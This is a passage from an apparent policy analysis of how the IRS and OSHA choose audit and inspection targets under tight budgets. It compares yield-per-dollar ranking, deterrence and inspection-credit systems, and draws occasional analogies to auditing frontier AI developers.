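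These hourly figures make audits of the richest group look somewhat more productive than they are. A revenue agent's hour costs more than a postal examiner's, and the IRS collects only about 47 per cent of the extra tax that its auditors recommend, and a smaller share in high-income audits. When it audits people who claim credits, it usually does so before paying them, so it already holds the money.

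The figures also make credit audits look more productive than they are, because the yield of a postal audit depends partly on how many people fail to respond. If a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters, the IRS closes the audit and records the extra tax as due. According to McTigue, 35 per cent of 2019 audits of people with incomes below $50,000 ended without a reply, and in about one in seven of those cases the first letter had come back as undeliverable. Some of these people were presumably entitled to the money.

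### Ranking returns by yield per dollar

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, worked out whom the IRS would audit if its only goal were revenue. They used 71,900 audits from the IRS's National Research Program, covering tax years 2010 to 2014. The program audits a random sample of taxpayers line by line. Ordinary audits couldn't answer the question because the IRS picks those returns on suspicion and learns nothing about the rest.

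In the random audits, the share of returns with an error of more than $200 rose roughly in step with income, and the largest errors were in the top tenth of earners. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than anyone except people earning nearly $1 million.

To find the most profitable audits, let *r*ᵢ be the tax that an audit of return *i* would recover, *c*ᵢ its cost and *a*ᵢ the share of such returns that the agency audits, from 0 to 1. With a budget *B*, the agency wants to

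maximise the sum of *a*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, while keeping the sum of *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ at or below *B*.

Mathematicians call this the fractional knapsack problem, because it resembles filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load when one may take part of an item. The solution is to rank the returns by *r*/*c*, work down the list until the money runs out, and audit only a fraction of the last group. Any other choice would spend money on a return with a lower ratio while leaving one with a higher ratio unaudited, and moving a dollar from the first to the second would recover more tax.

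Suppose the budget is $1,000 and the available audits are four postal audits, which each cost $100 and recover $2,000, and one in-person audit, which costs $1,000 and recovers $15,000. The postal audits return $20 per dollar spent and the in-person audit returns $15. Under the rule, $400 goes to the postal audits and the remaining $600 funds 60% of the in-person audit, for a total recovery of $17,000. If ten postal audits were available, the whole budget would go to them and recover $20,000.

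When thousands of taxpayers are alike, an agency can do six-tenths of an audit by auditing six in every ten of them. With only one such target, it has to do the whole audit or none. In the first example, an agency limited to whole audits should do the in-person audit and skip all four postal ones, because the in-person audit yields $15,000 and the postal ones yield $8,000 in total. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an auditor that ranks them by yield per dollar can wrongly choose cheaper audits over an expensive one that would yield more.

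The knapsack rule uses the same ranking by reward per dollar as the game with many developers. But Black and colleagues held taxpayers' errors fixed regardless of who was audited, whereas a developer in the game starts breaking the rules once it drops off the audit list.

They set the budget at $125 million a year, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time for these audits. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. When they ranked returns by predicted yield per dollar, nearly all the selected returns came from people with low incomes, whichever statistical model they used. This resembled the IRS's actual choices in 2014. With a model that predicted the size of errors, audits chosen by yield per dollar found $21.1 billion in unpaid tax by their measure, while auditing the largest predicted errors first, regardless of cost, found $2.2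 billion before the budget ran out.

These amounts are probably too high for low-income returns. Black and colleagues took costs from ordinary audits, which for poor people are mostly letters about one item, but errors from research audits that checked every line. Their calculation therefore assumes that a cheap letter finds everything a full examination would, and it implies a yield of about $169 per dollar spent. The IRS's own figures for credit audits, roughly $5,000 in extra tax for $150, imply about $33, though the two calculations may count costs differently. The research audits also miss some tax evasion by rich people, which makes audits of low-income returns look even better by comparison.

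Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's selection model, so they could not tell whether the agency ranked returns this way. They also pointed out that audits of low-income taxpayers are cheap partly because the IRS decided to do them by mail.

### Counting errors or counting money

Black and colleagues also compared models that predict whether a return contains an error with models that predict how large the error is. For this comparison, they fixed the number of audits at about 1.1 million a year rather than fixing the budget. A random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The older method approximates the one the IRS historically used.

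| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found | No-change rate | Cost of examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | Whether there is an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether there is an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How large the error is | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The no-change rate is the share of audits that end without an adjustment. The random forest that predicts whether a return has any error has by far the lowest no-change rate of the three, but its audits find the least money. It selects mostly low- and middle-income returns, where errors are small but easy to predict, and none from the top fifth of earners. It ranks a return with a 95 per cent chance of a $500 error above one with a 60 per cent chance of a $20,000 error, although the expected errors are $475 and $12,000.

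When the same method predicts dollar amounts, it moves most of the audits to high incomes and finds more than three times as much tax, but almost a quarter of the audits find nothing. The extra $420 million in examiners' time brings in about $7 billion. A high no-change rate can therefore result from looking where the large errors are, and an agency that treats it as a failure will tend to look for small, predictable errors instead.

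But measuring harm well doesn't help much if the budget is too small. The model that predicts error amounts needs four times the $125 million budget. With $125 million, auditing the largest predicted errors first found less tax ($2.2 billion) than auditing the most likely errors first ($3.7 billion), because a few expensive audits used up the money.

Black and colleagues also tried requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises. This lowered the error-predicting model's revenue by only $50 million, or less than 2 per cent, and raised its no-change rate from 3.5 to 4 per cent. By comparison, some standard methods for making algorithms fairer cut its revenue by more than three-quarters. But the requirement did no more than give everyone above the bottom 30 per cent of incomes the same audit rate.

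### What in-person audits return

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) found in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes returns more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. This seems to contradict the knapsack ranking.

A study of about 710,000 in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014 used the IRS's internal accounts to work out what each audit cost. The hours that auditors spent on a case made up only about a fifth of its full cost. The rest went on training, managers, benefits, buildings and computers. The average audit cost $6,418 and brought in $2.17 for each dollar spent.

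Auditing someone in the top 0.1 per cent of incomes cost about three times as much as auditing someone in the bottom half, but recovered about nineteen times as much revenue. An audit in the bottom half cost $5,218 on average and recovered about 96 cents per dollar spent. An audit in the top 0.1 per cent cost $15,170 and recovered $95,491, or $6.29 per dollar.

The average yield of past audits can be a misleading guide to where the next dollar should go, because an agency may already have done its most productive audits. Boning and colleagues checked this using the cuts of the early 2010s. The share of returns that the IRS audited in person fell by 47 per cent between tax years 2010 and 2014. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first, the yield of the remaining ones should have risen, but it hardly changed, going from 11.0 to 11.2 times the auditors' direct wages. The dropped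 audits had therefore been about as productive as the remaining ones. A fall in evasion could have hidden a rise in yield, but research audits over the same years showed no such fall.

The next audit is also cheaper than the average one, because some overheads don't grow with the number of audits. Boning and colleagues put these fixed costs at 27 per cent. Excluding them, an extra dollar spent auditing people between the 90th and 99th percentiles brings in $2.99.

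Most of the return comes from tax paid in the years after the audit. Boning and colleagues compared people the IRS had picked for random research audits with similar people it had not picked, and followed both groups for up to 14 years. The audited group paid about $300 more in tax each year, and the difference had not faded by the end. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the extra payments came to 3.2 times what the audit had recovered. Adding them to the $2.99 brings the return to about $12.50.

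Economists call this specific deterrence because it changes the behaviour of the person audited. An earlier study by DeBacker and colleagues found a negative effect among the top fifth of earners, meaning that audits reduced the tax they later paid. Boning and colleagues traced that result to a comparison that mixed audits from different years, which made audits appear to lower the tax paid by people who had had one unusually good year. Their estimates are positive at nearly every income level, but those for the top 1 per cent are too imprecise to rule out even a large negative effect.

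Audits also burden both honest and dishonest taxpayers with paperwork, advisers' fees and lost time. An earlier IRS survey valued this burden at $3,198 per in-person audit. When Boning and colleagues included it, each dollar of net revenue from people between the 20th and 30th income percentiles cost those people $1.40, compared with $1.13 for people between the 90th and 99th. The case for auditing richer people therefore still holds when taxpayers' costs are counted.

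### Why the two studies differ

Both studies cover returns from the same five years, so a change at the IRS can't explain why their results differ. They differ mainly because the studies compared different types of audit. Black and colleagues compared letters to poor people with visits to rich people, which cost up to 41 times as much. Boning and colleagues compared only visits, and found about a threefold difference in cost.

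The treatment of costs explains why the returns differ so much in size, but not why their order is reversed. Boning and colleagues added overheads in proportion to wages, which reduces every return by a similar factor. Leaving out fixed costs to estimate the return on one more audit then raises them all by a similar factor. The marginal estimate does show that the IRS wasn't already choosing in-person audits by their yield per dollar. IRS officials told Boning and colleagues that the agency aims for broad compliance and has no mandate simply to maximise revenue.

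Deterrence doesn't reverse the order either, because later payments are a similar multiple of initial revenue across most of the income range. But it does affect whether an audit is worth doing. Between the 20th and 30th income percentiles, an extra dollar spent on audits recovers $1.14 at first, but $4.78 once later payments are included. An agency that judged audits only by their findings would consider these audits barely worthwhile.

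We can't apply the same multiple to audits by letter. The Congressional Research Service reports that people audited over the credit tend to claim it less often in later years, even if the audit found them entitled to it. That would look like deterrence in the revenue figures, but part of it is honest people giving up a benefit.

The findings are therefore compatible, because a mail audit of a credit claimant can bring in more per dollar spent than an in-person audit of a moderately rich person, even though in-person audits bring in more from rich people than from poor ones. In the GAO figures, credit audits also brought in more per hour than audits of any income group except the very richest.

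Neither study measured general deterrence, the effect that the possibility of an audit has on people who aren't audited, which is the effect that matters in the inspection game. Boning and colleagues therefore call their estimates a possible lower bound. The 14-year results show that an audit can be worth several times what it finds, but not how much compliance among everyone else falls when the IRS cuts its audit rate.

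### An unintended result of the selection goal

The choice of yield measure also had an unintended effect on taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. The IRS doesn't use race to choose audits or collect data on it, so the researchers had to infer taxpayers' race statistically.

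According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of results from Elzayn and colleagues, 14 per cent of the disparity arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and 78 per cent arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues then simulated different goals for selecting credit returns to audit. Although both would save the government money, choosing the returns most likely to contain an overpaid credit selected Black households more often than choosing those likely to have the largest total underpayment.

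Later work by Hertz and colleagues found another cause besides the selection goal. The IRS estimated indirectly whether children lived with the person claiming them, and its errors raised the audit risk for Black claimants. In September 2023 the IRS said it would audit fewer credit claimants, test new ways of selecting them and put more effort into large partnerships.

### Large partnerships and large corporations

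A partnership doesn't pay income tax itself. Its profits pass to the partners, who may be people, companies or other partnerships. To find out who owes tax, an agent may have to trace the profits through many layers. GAO (2014) counted more than 10,000 large partnerships in 2011, most of which had at least six layers. Hundreds had more than 100,000 direct and indirect partners.

The IRS audited 0.8 per cent of large partnerships in 2012, but 27.1 per cent of large corporations. Both are big and expensive to examine, so size can't explain the gap, but partnerships are more opaque. That makes the contrast more like the one between open and closed AI systems than the one between small and large systems, although a partnership's structure makes it opaque even to an agency that can legally demand its records.

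Coverage has since fallen further. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) counted 20,052 partnerships with more than $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners in 2019, of which the IRS audited 54. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS for the Treasury, uses a lower threshold of $10 million in assets. It reports that the number of returns rose from 140,577 for 2011 to 334,686 for 2023, while the share examined fell from 2.7 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. This implies about 3,800 examinations for 2011 and fewer than 335 for 2023.

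More than 80 per cent of IRS audits of large partnerships between 2010 and 2018 ended without a change to the return, double the rate for large corporations. GAO suggests that the IRS may be choosing the wrong partnerships to audit or may not know how to find their errors. Many of the partnerships may also have paid what they owed. A no-change result is consistent with any of these explanations.

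Better selection has not solved the problem so far. For 2021 returns, the IRS used an AI model to screen 282,884 large partnerships and picked 82 for audit, according to CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026). By December 2025 it had closed 36 of the audits, 92 per cent of them without changing the return. TIGTA called these results preliminary, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits*. Audits that find nothing are also likely to finish sooner, so the 43 still under way may lead to changes more often.

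The IRS ran the model only once, although some partnerships file later in the year than others. The model couldn't select partnerships that filed after the screening, so a partnership could easily avoid scrutiny by filing later. The IRS has agreed to fix this. In an earlier audit, TIGTA (2025) found that the agency wasn't using examination results to check and improve its selection models, so it could keep choosing partnerships badly without learning from the audits that found nothing.

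If IRS audits miss most errors in partnership returns, more audits of the same kind may do little to deter those errors, as in the inspection game when the detection probability *d* is low.

### The staff cuts of 2025

The IRS lost 27 per cent of its examination and collection staff in the 2025 cuts. Its audit revenue fell 35 per cent. It started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals, and 27 per cent fewer of individuals with incomes above $400,000.

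Audits of people earning above $400,000 fell by slightly less than the rest, so their share of new audits rose by about 4 per cent. If the agency had responded by moving to cheaper audits, they should have fallen by more. Boning and colleagues found that in the 2010s, by contrast, spending on in-person audits fell by 46 to 61 per cent in the top tenth of incomes and by 31 to 42 per cent in the bottom half. Politics may be part of the reason the agency responded differently to the same kind of pressure in the two periods. In 2022 the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had told the IRS not to use new enforcement money to raise audit rates above their historical levels for people earning less than $400,000.

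Revenue fell by a larger percentage than the number of new audits, but this isn't good evidence of a shift to targets that are cheap to audit either. Audits bring in money over many years, so most of the revenue in 2025 came from audits that began earlier. In Boning and colleagues' data, 44 per cent of the revenue from in-person audits came in only after the case had gone to collections, and the cuts removed collection staff too. The IRS may also have lost the people who were best at finding large errors.

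Audit counts don't measure how thorough the audits were. An audit of someone with an income of $500,000 may be a letter about one deduction or a year of a revenue agent's work. The IRS could therefore have kept up the number of high-income audits by making them shallower, and we would need figures on hours and audit types to tell.

This test is of limited use for partnerships. The unit that audits large ones lost more than 20 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders*. Examination and collection as a whole lost at least as large a share. But coverage had already fallen below 0.1 per cent for 2023 returns, according to TIGTA, so there was very little auditing left to shift elsewhere.

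### Which steps of the AI argument hold for taxes

The tax evidence supports the first two steps of the argument that costly AI systems go unaudited. Audit costs differ greatly between targets, and the IRS's budget was too small to maintain its coverage. But the IRS partly created the cost differences by choosing to examine poor people by letter. AI auditors make a similar choice when they run a standard set of questions on small models and a months-long investigation on frontier ones, and a comparison of the yields then reflects the methods as much as the systems.

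The shortage of trained people matters as much as the shortage of money. A revenue agent takes years to train, so a sudden increase in funding would at first pay for mostly shallow audits. An AI institute short of specialists would face the same delay.

The evidence is mixed on the third step, that auditors choose by yield per dollar. Audit rates roughly followed yield per hour, and the IRS defended its credit audits as efficient. But when the IRS cut in-person audits, it didn't protect the most productive ones. It was balancing revenue against staffing, coverage and political instructions. AI auditors are likely to face similar pressures.

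The fourth step, that costly targets yield less per dollar, is false for rich individuals when audits of the same kind are compared. It may be true for partnerships, but their low yield could also mean that the IRS can't find the misreporting. The second possibility is more worrying for AI, because an auditor that can't detect faults in a complex system will conclude that auditing such systems is a poor use of its budget.

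The fifth step, that costly targets go unaudited, fits large partnerships well but large corporations poorly. The IRS audited more than a quarter of large corporations in 2012, even though they are among the most expensive taxpayers to audit.

The cuts of the 2010s lost the government several dollars for each dollar they saved, mostly in tax that people would have paid in the years after an audit. It is uncertain whether AI developers would also be more careful for years after an audit. A taxpayer learns from an audit which deductions the law forbids and has to file again the next year under almost the same rules, whereas an AI developer's next release is a different system, and often no law specifies what the developer should have done.

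## How workplace safety inspections are chosen and what they prevent

Nobody can observe the injuries that a safety inspection prevents, whereas tax auditors can count the money they recover. Economists can still measure what inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) prevent, because for years the agency chose some workplaces by lottery. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently. OSHA's records also suggest that whether it neglects a hazard depends more on how hard the hazard is to detect and prove than on the employer's size.

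### How OSHA chooses

OSHA's local offices have to respond first to imminent dangers, deaths and catastrophes, complaints and referrals, and reports of severe injuries (Kapust, *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, 2019). They also carry out planned inspections, many under programmes that focus on one hazard, such as combustible dust, or one industry, such as logging. OSHA made 17,170 planned inspections in the 2024 fiscal year, about as many as it made in response to such events, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026).

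Each year, OSHA and its state partners can inspect less than 1 per cent of the about 8 million workplaces OSHA is responsible for, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Barab (2026) quotes a newer, higher count of 11.6 million workplaces from the Labor Department's inspector general. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, calculates that at current staffing each workplace would be inspected once every 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

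The number of inspectors is also falling. OSHA had 846 in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO's 2026 report counts only 618 federal inspectors, plus 1,033 state inspectors in states that run their own programmes (Gaulin, 2026, *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*). OSHA's head, David Keeling, said in February 2026 that he wanted to fill 180 inspector vacancies, but a hiring freeze was still in place.

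### Site-Specific Targeting

Most planned inspections target a hazard or an industry, but Site-Specific Targeting selects individual workplaces using the injury figures that employers must send to OSHA. The agency ranks workplaces by how many injuries per 100 full-time workers kept someone off work or away from their normal duties. The program excludes construction, where sites come and go too quickly for last year's figures to be much use.

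The current version of the programme took effect in May 2025 and covers workplaces with at least 20 employees. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) describes four lists:

- workplaces with high injury rates in 2023, with separate thresholds for manufacturing and other industries
- workplaces whose rates were at least twice the national average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023
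- a random sample of workplaces that failed to send in their figures
- a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check whether the figures are accurate

A local office uses software to draw a batch of 5 to 50 workplaces at random from its lists. The office can visit them in any order, but it must open an inspection at every one before starting the next batch. This rule makes it somewhat harder for an office to keep postponing the workplaces that would take longest to inspect.

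Some employers can also predict when the programme will not select them, because OSHA removes a workplace from the inspection list if it has had a comprehensive inspection in the past 36 months. This gives them the same opportunity to neglect safety as a developer that knows its auditor has run out of money. The opportunity is limited, since a complaint or a death can still prompt an inspection, and employers on OSHA's list of severe violators get no exemption.

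Site-Specific Targeting is well designed but small. It led to 652 inspections in the 20 months to December 2024, or about 390 a year, which is roughly 2 per cent of OSHA's planned inspections. These inspections found more violations than other planned inspections outside construction, though about the same number of serious ones. OSHA takes this as evidence that the programme works, but the number of violations found doesn't show how many injuries the inspections prevented.

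### The inspection lottery

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured what inspections prevent, using an earlier version of the programme. Each year OSHA drew up a main list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. Many of its 81 local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list. These offices entered the number of inspections they could manage, and software picked that many workplaces at random.

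Johnson and colleagues compared the workplaces the software had picked with those it hadn't. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, and OSHA had assigned 6,977 of them to inspection. More than half of the sample was in manufacturing. Employers didn't know they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so workplaces that weren't inspected had no special reason to improve.

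On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. A serious injury here is one that keeps the worker off the job for at least a day. These figures imply that a workplace on these lists would otherwise have had about 27 such injuries over that period.

The estimate is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the research, gives more weight to the analysis the researchers registered in advance. In that analysis, each inspection led to 0.8 fewer injuries over four years, a 4 per cent reduction. Arnold Ventures calls this result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time.

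The lower figure is probably too low because it isn't adjusted for inspections in the comparison group. OSHA kept drawing workplaces from new lists, so after four years it had inspected 28 per cent of those it had not picked at first, compared with 78 per cent of those it had.

Other evaluations of the programme were less favourable. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect on injuries or compliance, though it could not rule out a modest benefit. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off for inspection with those just below it. It found that inspections reduced injuries in the following calendar year but had no effect after that. Together, the studies suggest that inspections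 prevent some injuries, but it is uncertain how many and for how long.

Even the low estimate would make these inspections worthwhile. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and everyone else a total of $53,529. Preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 about $128,000. These figures leave out what employers spend on making the workplace safer.

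Evidence from California supports the same conclusion. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Science*, studied the results of the state's random inspections of workplaces in dangerous industries. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, reports that injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent. This implies that the average injury cost about 18 per cent less, so inspections may have done most to prevent the worst injuries or make them less severe. The trade magazine ISHN reported on the research in *Study*, whose headline states that inspections "don't destroy jobs".

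### Where an inspection prevents the most harm

An inspection can prevent more injuries at a safer workplace than at a more dangerous one. Suppose one factory will have 40 serious injuries over the next five years, and an inspection would prevent 5 per cent of them. Another will have 20, but its managers would fix whatever the inspector pointed out, which would prevent 20 per cent. Inspecting the first factory would prevent two injuries and inspecting the second would prevent four, so an agency that wants to reduce injuries should inspect the second.

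Johnson and colleagues tested both ways of choosing workplaces to inspect. They trained one statistical model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to estimate how many an inspection would prevent. The models used past injuries, hours worked, industry, location, earlier complaints and how promptly the business paid its bills. They built the models on half of the lottery sample and tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 random splits.

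OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have done nearly as well. The researchers valued the gain from either method at up to $850 million over the decade.

The results may be similar partly because inspections prevent roughly the same percentage of injuries in many workplaces. If every inspection prevented 9 per cent of a workplace's injuries, the two rankings would be identical, because the workplace with the most injuries would also have the most preventable ones.

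The other reason is that expected injuries are much easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. The model accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in injuries between workplaces, and the researchers could check its predictions against what later happened. They couldn't check the predicted effect of an inspection on any single workplace, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without one. Ranking workplaces by that effect is better in principle, but it can lose its advantage if the estimates are poor.

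In a test on the lists for 2007 to 2010, the simpler ranking came out slightly ahead, but the margin of error was too wide to say which ranking was better. Assigning an inspection to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year per workplace, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted effect. In one version of this test, the models used only data from 2001 to 2006, so OSHA could have used the method at the time.

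OSHA's own ranking differed from both in two ways. It relied on old figures (the 2008 list used injuries from 2006), and one bad year could put a workplace on the list. It also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, whereas Johnson and colleagues predicted the total number of injuries. A warehouse with 50 workers and 12 injuries per 100 has six injuries a year, while a factory with 1,000 workers and half that rate has 60. OSHA would rank the warehouse first, but if an inspection prevents 9 per cent of injuries at either workplace, inspecting the factory prevents ten times as many.

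A ranking by rate can therefore lead an agency to neglect large targets even if the agency ignores cost. The factory would take longer to inspect, so an agency short of inspector hours would gain less from switching to it than one would expect from these numbers. But the factory would still be the better choice unless its inspection took more than ten times as long.

### Publicity and deterrence beyond the inspected workplace

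The lottery can't measure general deterrence, because that would reduce injuries both at the workplaces OSHA picked and at those it passed over. OSHA visits so few workplaces that even a small deterrent effect on the others could prevent more injuries than the inspections do directly.

Johnson (2020) found a large effect of this kind in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Employers fined slightly more than that amount are probably much like those fined slightly less, except for the press release, so Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group in the same industry. Those near a publicised employer complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. At $3,400 each, those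 inspections would have cost about $700,000.

Private warnings seem to do much less than press releases. OSHA used to write to workplaces with high injury rates to tell them their rates were high. The Department of Labor's evaluation found no significant effect from these letters. Employers could have worked out the same thing from their own records, whereas a press release informs workers, customers and competitors of a violation.

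Given these results, ranking targets by what an inspection finds or prevents at the inspected workplace may be misleading. A long inspection that ends in a large, public penalty may rank below several short ones yet do more for safety across the industry. Publicity can't replace inspections, despite the comparison with 210 inspections, because OSHA has nothing to announce until an inspector finds a violation.

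### Counting inspections

For most of its history, OSHA measured its enforcement mainly by the number of inspections it completed. Kapust, a senior OSHA official, wrote that this had created "an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". An office manager with a target of 100 inspections could reach it sooner by visiting building sites than by spending weeks in an oil refinery. The auditor in the budget example, who is rewarded for each completed audit, has a similar incentive.

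In October 2015 OSHA began to give offices more credit for difficult inspections. David Michaels, then its head, explained that "all inspections aren't equal", according to National Law Review's *Complex OSHA Inspections to Get More Attention Under New Enforcement Weighting*. A routine inspection counted as one enforcement unit. An inspection of how a refinery or chemical plant prevents explosions and toxic leaks counted as seven, as JD Supra's *OSHA Updates Its Field Operations Manual* reports.

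The credit for a type of inspection came mainly from a formula in a white paper by OSHA (2019):

units = ½ × (average days from start to finish ÷ 36 + average staff hours ÷ 27.8)

The average across all inspections is 36 days and 27.8 hours. A type that took 72 days and 139 hours would receive ½ × (2 + 5) = 3.5 units. If offices receive credit in proportion to the work, they have no reason to prefer quick inspections or slow ones.

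OSHA's figures show no sign that the new system led to more complex inspections. The share of inspections that earned extra credit fell from 13.8 per cent in the 2016 budget year to 11.8 per cent in 2018. OSHA made 238 inspections under its chemical plant programme in 2016, 137 in 2017 and 231 in 2018. The system also gave extra credit for inspections about workplace violence and poor ergonomics, such as repeated heavy lifting. Between 2016 and 2018, inspections that led to a warning letter fell from 80 to 53 for violence and from 79 to 32 for ergonomics.

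This is weak evidence that the weights failed. The figures start after the system began, so they can't show whether complex inspections jumped in its first year. A new president also took office in January 2017, and local offices can't choose how many deaths they have to investigate. But if the weights had strongly affected what managers chose to inspect, the effect should have been visible by 2018.

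OSHA replaced the system for the 2020 budget year because time was "not the only major factor" in an inspection's impact. The new version multiplies the time-based credit by a factor that reflects the agency's priorities:

| Type of inspection | Credit based on time | Final credit | Final credit relative to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases and other major cases | 5.5 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Deaths, catastrophes and chemical plants | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
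| Planned inspections for falls, trenches, electrical hazards and moving objects | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Planned inspections for amputations, heat, violence and some other hazards | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| All others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how much credit an office earns for a given amount of work. OSHA says the new system encourages complex inspections, and the most complex ones do earn the most units each. But an office that wanted as many units as possible would look for fall hazards and open trenches. Those inspections take about half as long as the average and earn three times the basic credit, so they earn about six times as much credit per hour as an average-length inspection at the basic rate. The new system also cut the credit for inspecting a chemical plant from seven units to five and raised the credit for a planned fall inspection, in most cases from one to three.

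The change may still have been right. The hazards in the third row are among the leading causes of death at work, and an agency that can prevent deaths with quick inspections should do so. In that case, OSHA gives quick inspections more weight because it thinks they save more lives, whereas under the old count offices favoured them merely because they were quick. But an office that responds to the weights would make the same choice whether or not OSHA is right. OSHA doesn't derive the priority factors from measured reductions in injuries, though Johnson and colleagues' results would have allowed it to.

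Both systems gave credit for an inspection regardless of how many violations it found. An inspector therefore lost nothing by visiting a workplace that turned out to be safe, which avoids the bias of an agency that treats a high no-change rate as a failure.

Keeling has said he won't judge OSHA by the number of its inspections or citations, but its budget still includes an inspection figure. The administration proposed 24,929 inspections for the 2026 budget year, according to ISHN's *Workplace safety news*, about 22 per cent fewer than OSHA made in 2018.

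The kinds of cases OSHA pursues may already have changed along with its number of inspectors. Between April and September 2025, inspections fell by 20 per cent compared with the year before, while findings of willful (knowing) violations fell by more than 40 per cent (Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline*, 2026), so willful findings per inspection fell by at least a quarter. Proving that an employer knew about a violation takes more work than proving the violation itself, so an agency short of staff might give up those cases first. The drop could also have happened because OSHA's leaders told inspectors to be more lenient, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and five colleagues are investigating.

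### Why small employers are inspected less

Limited budgets don't always steer inspectors towards the workplaces that are cheapest to inspect. An inspector can walk round a small workshop much faster than a car factory, but OSHA's rules for planned inspections favour larger workplaces. Site-Specific Targeting leaves out workplaces with fewer than 20 employees, and for most of the 2000s it left out those with fewer than 40.

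Congress also attaches a condition to OSHA's budget every year that restricts inspections of small employers in industries it considers low-risk. In September 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general warned that OSHA might have made nearly 500 forbidden inspections in 14 months. OSHA checked 27 of them and found that four met none of the permitted exceptions, while the other 23 were errors in its records, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

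In *Enforcing OSHA*, Weil (1991) similarly reported that unionised factories were more likely than others to be inspected, faced closer scrutiny during inspections and paid higher penalties. Unions are more common in large workplaces, and they help workers use their rights to complain and to accompany the inspector. A union can make an inspection longer and more expensive, but it also gives OSHA a reason to inspect and someone on site who knows where the problems are.

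Exempting small employers can leave serious dangers unexamined. Workers who cut engineered stone for kitchen counters breathe in silica dust, which can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. By November 2025, California had confirmed 432 cases linked to this material, with at least 25 deaths and 48 lung transplants. Keeling told Bloomberg Law that OSHA struggles to reach the shops that cut it, some of which have only one to three workers. Inspecting a three-person shop would be cheap, but these shops are hard to find. They share an industry code with businesses that cut natural stone, so OSHA can't easily pick them out of its records, and the disease can take years to appear.

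### What complaints and injury reports leave out

About half of OSHA's inspections begin with a complaint, an accident or a referral. Complaints are valuable because the agency learns from them about conditions it could never afford to monitor. Some also take few resources because OSHA handles them by phone or email without a visit. In 2019 it proposed to give its offices one unit of credit for every nine such inquiries.

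Complaints lead inspectors to hazards that workers notice and are willing to report. Anyone can see the danger to a worker on a roof without a harness, but someone breathing silica dust may feel well for years. Workers who fear losing their jobs may say nothing about either. An agency that follows complaints will therefore find many real violations while neglecting places where people don't know about the hazard or are afraid to speak. Inspections prompted by accident reports begin only after someone has been hurt.

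Injury figures could fill some of these gaps, but they come from employers. Between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59 per cent of the establishments required to send OSHA annual injury reports failed to do so. OSHA couldn't tell which employers had to report, so it could neither remind them nor effectively penalise them. Employers can also lower their chance of an inspection by hiding some injuries.

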